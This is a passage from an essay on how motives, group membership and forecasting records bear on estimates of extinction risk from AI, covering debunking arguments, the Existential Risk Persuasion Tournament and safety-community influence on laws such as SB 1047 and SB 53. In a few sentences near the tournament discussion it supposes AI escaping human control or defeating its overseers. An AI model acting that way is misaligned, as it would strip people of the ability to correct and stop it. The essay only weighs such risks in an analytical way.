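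The Harvard audience shows how hard it can be to tell deference from learning. After about an hour of talk and discussion, 60% of those who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers had more to learn, so good arguments should have moved them most, but they were also least able to spot bad ones. Their confidence rose the most. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. If a persuasive sceptic had moved the newcomers in a similar audience just as far in the other direction, the shifts would have been better evidence of the speakers' persuasiveness than of the risk from AI.

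### Hope of salvation and fear of death

Scholars of religion have long noticed that talk about superintelligence resembles talk about the end of the world. In a 2008 chapter, "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", James Hughes treats millennialism, the expectation that the present world will soon collapse and give way to a perfect one, as a set of mental habits that anyone can fall into. Hughes, a transhumanist, finds these habits in both religious and secular movements, including his own. He thinks they can lead people to be too optimistic or pessimistic, to believe fatalistically that nothing can be done, or to believe out of vanity that a small elite will save everybody. He doesn't conclude that the fears are baseless, and he thinks people who expect a catastrophe can push slow institutions into preventing one.

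Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a new one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In these books, intelligent machines bring about the new world, and people upload their minds to live in it. He also argued that such promises bring the field prestige and money.

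The pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil much better than it fits people who fear extinction. Apocalyptic religion comforts believers by promising that they will be saved, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, including believers. A person who longs for a machine that can cure ageing has a strong reason to play down the danger and oppose any delay. If the hope of salvation biases estimates of the risk, it should mostly lower them.

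Membership could still bias the dates people predict. One popular claim is that people predict the singularity will come just before they would otherwise die, so that they can be saved. This is called the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If the law holds, a 35-year-old should expect the singularity in about 40 years and a 70-year-old in about 10.

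In their 2012 paper "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To", Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They compared 95 published predictions with each forecaster's life expectancy and found no such pattern. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, and experts and amateurs were similar in this. A 35-year-old who expects AI in 20 years also expects to live to see it, but only because of their age. Forecasters may instead favor this range because 20 years is soon enough to interest a funder and far enough away that nobody will soon prove them wrong.

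Armstrong and Sotala had ties to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, so they had an interest in this result. They also studied only published predictions, and people who don't expect AI for 200 years seldom write about it. But Grace's much larger survey supports the same conclusion. If fear of death made people predict AI sooner, researchers with long careers should have given earlier dates than beginners, but time in the field had no significant effect.

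### Salaries and shares

The effect of money is easier to test than the effect of hope, because some people have much more money at stake than others. If pay distorted estimates, researchers in companies should give different answers from researchers in universities. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% in both groups, but the London survey found that company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. These comparisons are a rough test, because "industry" covers thousands of firms and most of these researchers would not become rich if a leading AI company succeeded.

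Some of the people who would become rich from AI are among the most worried about it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, said publicly that there was a chance of more than 10% that AI could kill everyone, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate, which covers the next decade, with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams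 of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. The three men were answering different questions, so averaging their numbers would be misleading.

A warning can serve a company by making its product sound powerful, so an employee who gives a high estimate of the risk is not necessarily speaking against their own interest. A request to slow down is better evidence of sincerity because it could cost the employee money. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that staff, including senior executives, asked the American government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI development. But they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, and they gave up very little by signing, much less than the researcher who resigned.

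Beliefs about the risk affect who works at AI companies. People who think that AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, or leave, and people who see no danger have little reason to apply for a job in alignment. Those who remain will often believe that the danger is serious and that their employer can reduce it, even if their salary had no influence on their views.

### From a suspect cause to a false belief

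Critics who explain the fear of AI by religious longing or by money often go on to dismiss the fear itself. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Members of the AI safety community believe that AI is dangerous because of something other than evidence, such as hope, fear, pay or the opinions of their friends.
2. That cause would have made them believe it even if AI were safe.
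3. If so, the fact that they believe it is no evidence that AI is dangerous.
4. Nobody has any other good evidence that AI is dangerous.
5. Therefore nobody has a good reason to believe that it is.

The first two premises are claims about psychology. They are probably true of some members, though Yudkowsky's change of mind is hard to fit in, since his hopes had pointed the other way. The third premise is sound, and a little probability theory shows what it implies. A person who learns that somebody believes in the danger should update like this:

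new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of the belief if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the belief if AI is safe).

If the cause would have produced the belief whether or not the risk is real, the belief is equally likely in both cases, so the ratio of the two chances is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who started at 5% should still be at 5%. Debunking a believer in this way is a reason to disregard their testimony, but not to treat it as evidence of safety.

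The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, that there is no other evidence, and no fact about the believers can support it. An insurance salesman profits from people's fear of fire, but that has no effect on how often houses burn down. To defend the premise, a critic has to examine how AI systems behave in tests, how well companies can control them and whether the arguments about goals are sound. Those are the questions in the ordinary debate about AI, and the believers' psychology doesn't help answer them.

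Even the conclusion in line 5 falls short of what many critics want, since it would make the belief unjustified but not necessarily false. Inferring that a belief is false from its origin is the genetic fallacy. Debunking is still useful to people who can't assess the arguments and have to decide whom to trust. If they learn that a group's members mostly selected themselves or copied each other, they should no longer be impressed by its size.

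The same argument applies equally to the other groups. A venture capitalist with a fortune in AI companies would probably call AI safe whether or not it was, so the capitalist's confidence is weak evidence of safety. Accelerationists might answer that they invested because they were already optimistic, and that people who risk their own money must be sincere. Their investments are evidence that they expect AI to be profitable, but not evidence about the risk of extinction. An investor who ignores that risk profits if all goes well and fares no worse than everyone else if it doesn't.

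Sceptics have motives too. A professor who has said for twenty years that machines can't think would be embarrassed to be wrong. AI ethics researchers compete with safety researchers for money and attention. Nearly everyone would rather not believe that AI may kill their children. Selection also matters, because students who become convinced that extinction is likely will probably go into AI safety, which leaves researchers in other fields slightly less worried on average. In the London survey, 10% of researchers who didn't think AGI inevitable named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who did. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 1% of the first group and 5% of the second. Ignorance of the safety literature may also explain some scepticism, but not that of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who were well read.

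A belief can have a suspect cause, such as membership in a group, and still be true. The belief that AI is dangerous and the belief that it is safe both have suspect causes, yet one of them must be roughly right.

### People who came to worry from outside

A warning about AI is more valuable as evidence when the usual reasons to suspect bias don't apply. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became famous for their work on neural networks. They didn't need the AI safety community's money or approval, and warning about AI meant admitting that their life's work might end in disaster. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate of the risk as 50%, a figure it takes from a list on Wikipedia. Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

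Hinton and Bengio's testimony undermines any claim that people fear AI only because they once hoped it would save them, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Journalists quote them because they are worried, which is another selection effect. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who thinks the fears are misplaced, so a reporter who picked all three laureates without knowing their views would have found two worried and one not. The broadest sample of researchers with no special tie to the AI safety community is still Grace's survey, whose median estimate was 5%. Hinton's and Bengio's views are also not fully independent of each other or of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's.

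Other recent warnings come from people whose positions are harder to classify. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, which aimed to remove restrictions on the industry. By September 2026 he was working for OpenAI and wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He came from outside the AI safety community, but his employer has an interest in the subject. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and a sizable minority feared that AI would slip out of human control. Few people enter national security because of LessWrong, but the field does attract people who look for threats.

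An insider's change of mind can be as informative as an outsider's. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has worried about AI for many years, so his concern alone is not new information. But Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano "now" sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Selection can explain why an alignment researcher has a high estimate, but not why the estimate rises after he joins the field. A fair use of such changes would also count the people who move the other way. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, for example, had both worked on alignment when they argued in 2023 that AI would be easy to control. Nobody has made a full count of changes in both directions.

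Hinton has given two estimates of the risk. He says his own view is above 50%, but he usually gives 10% to 20% to take account of other experts who are less worried. The lower estimate already includes other people's opinions, so averaging it with theirs counts them twice. Giving both estimates avoids this problem, but most surveys, including Grace's, ask for a single number and leave it unclear which kind people have given.

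## What forecasting records show about which group to trust

Someone who can't judge the arguments about AI and distrusts everybody's motives can still ask who has been right before. People trust weather forecasters on this basis without knowing any meteorology. But nobody has a record of predicting extinction. The closest substitute is to ask people about both extinction and the near term, then check later whether those with the most accurate near-term forecasts were more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute began collecting the data for this in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

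### How the tournament worked

From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had earned the name in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, on questions such as who would win a foreign election. The other 80 were experts. (Some of the institute's summaries swap the two numbers, but its full report lists 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, which makes 80.)

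Ezra Karger, the economist who ran the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first gave estimates alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' views. Participants could revise their estimates at every stage and had to explain them. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners got cash.

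For questions with an answer by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside to reward accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which means a rule that makes honesty the best policy. The best-known example penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance, and reports a chance of *x*, can expect a penalty of

0.1 × (1 − *x*)² + 0.9 × *x*².

Reporting 10% gives 0.09. Reporting 0% gives 0.10 and reporting 30% gives 0.13, so shading the number either way costs money.

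Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for questions about the year 2100. On the long-run questions, participants gave their own opinions unpaid, and were rewarded for correctly predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger's team had tried this method, called reciprocal scoring, on 1,500 members of the public. People asked to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But that experiment used short-run questions, and the tournament's headline estimates are the unpaid opinions.

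| Median chance by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes bring extinction | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |

"Extinction" here included a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The two groups agreed about asteroids, for which the geological record provides a base rate, so the experts weren't giving higher estimates for every unlikely event. The groups also agreed more about AI's abilities than about its consequences. The median expert expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in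 some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

Four months of argument left the two groups far apart on the risk of extinction from AI. The experts' median forecast fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high, down from twelve. The narrowing is also doubtful evidence of persuasion, because 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and news about AI safety may have changed the forecasts of some who stayed.

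Karger, who followed the discussions, thought some exchanges were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one, an expert relied on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust a random philosopher. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also found many superforecasters convinced that recent AI progress was another round of hype; the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

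The blogger Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He felt he ought to defer to such a well-designed tournament, but McCluskey's account, which he quotes at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, made this harder. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%.

### What the guest list explains

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had recruited through organisations working on existential risk as well as universities, companies, blogs and Twitter, and Karger calls the result "a convenience sample". The difference in attendance does not by itself show that the experts' 3% is just the opinion of effective altruists.

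The percentages alone can't settle that. Suppose every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't. The median expert would then be a non-attender with

50 ÷ 58 ≈ 86%

of the other non-attenders below. In that case most experts outside the movement might have been as relaxed as the superforecasters. It is equally possible that attenders and non-attenders gave much the same answers. Nor does the 42% describe the AI experts in particular, since it covers all 80.

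The nuclear estimates are better evidence, and they count against the simple explanation. Nuclear experts rated the risk from their subject about seven times as high as superforecasters did, nearly the same ratio as for AI. Their estimate of 0.55% is also more than five times what Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, had given for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century. There were only 12 nuclear experts, but effective altruism probably wasn't what made them more pessimistic than Ord. People in any field may choose to study the dangers that already worry them.

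Selection affected the superforecasters too. Three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were plainly wrong and the exercise wouldn't be fun, so those who stayed may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend dozens of hours on forecasts. One reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* made the untested suggestion that joining such a tournament is stranger for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

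Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They see this as a sign that people look for evidence to confirm their beliefs when no result will prove them wrong. They may be right, but the superforecasters did better than the experts at this task because they were good at predicting one another, which is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. They are a small group who have discussed forecasts together for years, and they were about as good as the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

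It is also unclear what any of these small numbers mean. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, the typical estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million when people first saw the odds of other rare events. When the researchers left the lowest odds off the list, several people picked the lowest that remained. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but nobody had tried the same experiment on them when Karger gave the interview.

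### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about AI's results on tests: MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (general knowledge), QuALITY (reading), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

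| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters much more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each line of the table shows how strongly that result favours the experts, and the ratios run from 2.2 to 3.7. The four results aren't independent, because all of them reflect language models improving faster than people expected. The combined evidence is therefore probably closer in strength to a single line of the table than to the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying all four ratios.

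Over all 38 questions, the two groups were nearly equally accurate. The experts' worst forecasts were about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their success on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about new technology more than special insight.

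Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat the educated public but failed to beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and such formulas tend to do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show that it beat the trend formula.

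Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Karger had half expected this, because the participants most and least worried about extinction had given similar answers to most of the short-run questions. If two people predict the same thing for 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100, so the lack of correlation doesn't support either side.

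### Forecasts made since

More recent forecasts about AI show the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A reader who expected whatever the company heads promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

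Todd co-founded the AGI-focused 80,000 Hours, so he might be expected to welcome this result, but he also reports a poor forecast of his own. In March 2025 he wrote that if the trend continued, models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% in September.

"Almost everyone" is a slight overstatement, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in another forecasting survey with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%. Cybench, a test of hacking, was the only benchmark where the median was 20 points too low. Those forecasters had a shorter horizon than Todd's, which makes forecasting easier.

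The Forecasting Research Institute has also set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to collect experts' predictions about AI progress over time. In 2022, too few participants answered the short-run questions both early and late for anyone to trace how their views changed. A panel can track those changes, and could show whether experts who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress also revise their estimates of the danger.

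AI systems may soon have a better forecasting record than any group of people. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they already equal or beat the top human forecasters on the usual kinds of question. How well they do on unusual kinds is unknown, and questions about extinction are extremely unusual.

### Why speed settles only part of it

The AI forecasts scored so far bear mainly on the first of the four steps to catastrophe, the arrival of AI far more capable than people. They don't test whether its goals would conflict with ours, or whether anyone could stop it in time. If the sceptic who gave each step a chance of 0.3 now raises the first to 0.95 and leaves the rest alone, the total goes from 0.8% to

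0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 2.6%.

The sceptic should be three times as worried, and is still nowhere near the 41% of someone who gave every step 0.8.

The tournament's participants reasoned in much the same way. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, and the AI experts' rose to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' even when both groups assumed the experts' view of the technology.

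Faster progress could also affect the other steps, because it leaves less time to find and fix a dangerous goal. And people who misjudged how quickly AI would learn mathematics may have misjudged other things about it. But AI has become far more capable than superforecasters expected without causing a catastrophe, and a sceptic can fairly count this as mild evidence that people can manage it. Someone who expects trouble only once AI can defeat its overseers will reply that AI can't do that yet, so the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence that people could manage it then.

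Some of the tournament's remaining questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. This is another question about how fast AI will advance, and better questions are hard to write. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up collaboration, the best question found would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' forecasts.

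Even waiting until 2100 would hardly help. If humanity is still here, people who said 0.38% will have done better than people who said 3%, but only by a ratio of

0.9962 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03,

which is next to nothing. If humanity is gone, nobody will be keeping score.

Karger advises putting both groups' estimates into a decision and seeing whether the answer changes. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But the estimates lead to different answers on whether to slow AI down. On the assumptions most generous to Andreessen, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. A useful year of safety research might achieve that if the experts are right, because their estimate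 of the risk is four times as large, but no amount of research could if the superforecasters are right, because their estimate is only about half that size.

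## How the groups reach governments, companies and elections

People who make decisions about AI seldom weigh both groups' estimates, although Karger recommends it. They mostly hear from whoever advises them, works for them or spends money on their elections. The spending is fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to show that it changed a decision.

### Grants, fellows and advisers

The AI safety community's best-funded route into government starts with Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has paid for people who work in and around government. Much of its AI money has also gone to research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the foundation's spending on alignment research at $336 million.

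Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A fellow costs the office nothing and may know more about AI than anyone else there, so a senator who needs a briefing or a list of witnesses has an obvious person to ask. Horizon denied that it promoted particular policies.

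Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile blog post about Politico's findings, concluded that the network wanted policies that favour Silicon Valley. Sacks, by contrast, accuses groups linked to effective altruism of burdening American companies with rules. Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, which is evidence that they had access but doesn't show whether they changed anything. Finding that out would require comparing the bills and votes of offices that took a fellow with those of similar offices that didn't.

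The evidence is better for RAND, a research institute that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biological risks. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The funding and RAND's staff can therefore be linked to a specific rule, though the White House had also been negotiating with the AI companies all year. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

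In Britain, people from the AI safety community helped build a government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced models and chose the investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and had recently published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Bengio and Christiano joined his advisory board. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which has continued since Sunak left office and is now called the AI Security Institute. But Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis a few weeks before he appointed Hogarth, so it is unclear how much of the credit for the institute belongs to the safety community and how much to the companies.

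In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) found that officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan were voicing concerns that had started in the AI safety community. A bipartisan group of senators had just included a section on AI's risks in its plan for AI policy. Yet the 2023 letter calling for a pause had not slowed development, and regulation didn't seem to have changed the companies' long-term ambitions. Officials can easily adopt a group's vocabulary, so a better test of its influence is what happens to proposals that would cost companies money.

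### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the AI safety community's most important bill, in February 2024. Three organisations sponsored it, which in California means that they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. One was the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Another, Economic Security Action California, works on incomes and corporate power. The third, Encode Justice, began in 2020 as a student campaign against a ballot measure that would have used algorithms to help decide who stays in jail before trial, the kind of harm AI ethics researchers study.

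Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got many of the changes it wanted, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether people used a model in a risky setting.

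Newsom then asked a group of experts, whose leaders included Li, to recommend a better approach. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency, and Wiener wrote much of the report into a new bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored this bill too, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Industry associations opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted certain federal or European commitments. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

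| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Main penalty | Lawsuits by the state over severe harm, with fines tied to the cost of training | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
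| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 still addresses catastrophic risk, the safety groups' subject, which few legislators had considered before 2023. The companies got most of the expensive requirements removed. They may have influenced the outcome less than the table suggests, because Newsom may have vetoed the first bill for the reasons he gave. Still, he signed only the version that required large developers to do roughly what several of them already did voluntarily.

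Vox credits Anthropic with helping to write both California's SB 53 and a similar law in New York. A company might do this because it takes the danger seriously or because it wants rules that burden its smaller rivals. SB 53 gives little support to the second explanation, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What companies spend on lobbying

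Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the U.S. federal government. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that covered all its federal lobbying, not only AI. The filings leave out lobbying of state governments, gifts to research institutes and most advertising.

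Comparing these sums with Coefficient Giving's grants would be misleading, because most of the grants pay for research that may never reach an official, while companies pay lobbyists to persuade officials. The industry also has access that doesn't appear in the filings, through investors such as Sacks and Krishnan who have advised Trump.

The industry has had mixed results. The Senate voted overwhelmingly against stopping states from regulating AI, but Trump later issued an executive order that attempted part of what the Senate had rejected. An investor's friendship with the president may therefore have achieved more than years of lobbying Congress, though a later president could revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

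Anthropic helped write two of the state AI laws, but it also has its own proposal for overriding state laws. Its draft of a federal AI bill leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the AI safety community's fears, found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a bill already under discussion. He wasn't sure the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

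### Effective altruists inside the AI companies

DeepMind grew out of the older network around Yudkowsky's institute before effective altruism had its name, and effective altruists had no part in founding it. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that many effective altruists have since gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety.

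Effective altruists briefly had real power at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 came with a board seat for Karnofsky, who held it until 2021. In November 2023 four directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and within five days Altman was back and both women were leaving the board. The directors never said they had acted over safety, so the episode is weak evidence of what effective altruists wanted. It is better evidence that a board seat gives limited power when the employees and the main investor oppose the board.

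The movement's ties to Anthropic are much closer. According to Vox, Dario and Daniela Amodei lived in an effective altruist group house with Karnofsky in the mid-2010s, and Daniela married Karnofsky in 2017. In 2020 the siblings and about 15 colleagues decided that OpenAI was putting speed before safety and left to found Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round, Moskovitz took part, and Bankman-Fried later invested far more than either. Scribner notes that neither Amodei has called themselves an effective altruist.

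Some of the ties are part of Anthropic's governance. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses some of the company's directors. The first five trustees, named in 2023, included RAND's chief executive, the head of an umbrella organisation for effective altruist charities, and Christiano.

People have also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) recalls that his team at the foundation was set up to investigate four hypotheses, "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." After almost seven years there, he took a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he says he speaks only for himself.

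Anthropic has sometimes acted as a safety-minded founder would hope. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration put it on a national security blacklist. The Pentagon then made an agreement with OpenAI, so Anthropic's refusal may have changed little except which company did the work. Vox reports that in the same month Anthropic, citing competition and the lack of regulation, dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its understanding and control of them.

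### Is the movement too close to the companies?

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Connor Williams (2026) published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should now take the lead.

The listing makes the financial side of his charge much more serious. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) points out that the company employs many new millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. Some of their money will probably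 go to AI safety.

Planned donations of Anthropic shares create a conflict of interest even for people who want nothing for themselves. Suppose donors plan to give AI safety groups $10 billion in Anthropic shares, and a law that slows AI development would halve the value of those shares. The groups would lose $5 billion they had meant to spend on reducing the risk from AI. They should still support the law if it reduces the risk by more than $5 billion of their own work would. But people usually overrate their own work, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to correct them.

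*P(doom)*, a student newspaper column (Mathur, 2026), quotes Tallinn's defence of his stake in Anthropic: "I'm investing because I'm terrified AI will kill us all." He presumably means that an investor can help keep a company careful. Anthropic similarly argues that it must build the most powerful models to find out what is wrong with them, since tests on the fifth-best model would reveal little about the most dangerous one.

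Effective altruists can also point out that groups the movement helped to fund wrote SB 1047, which would have bound Anthropic as well as its rivals, and that people in and around the movement are among those demanding a halt. This is evidence against the claim that shares have bought the whole movement's silence, but it is consistent with a narrower version of Williams's charge, that the people with the most money and the best access will stop short of anything that would badly hurt Anthropic. Anthropic gave up its safety pledge when keeping it might have meant falling behind, which supports the narrower version.

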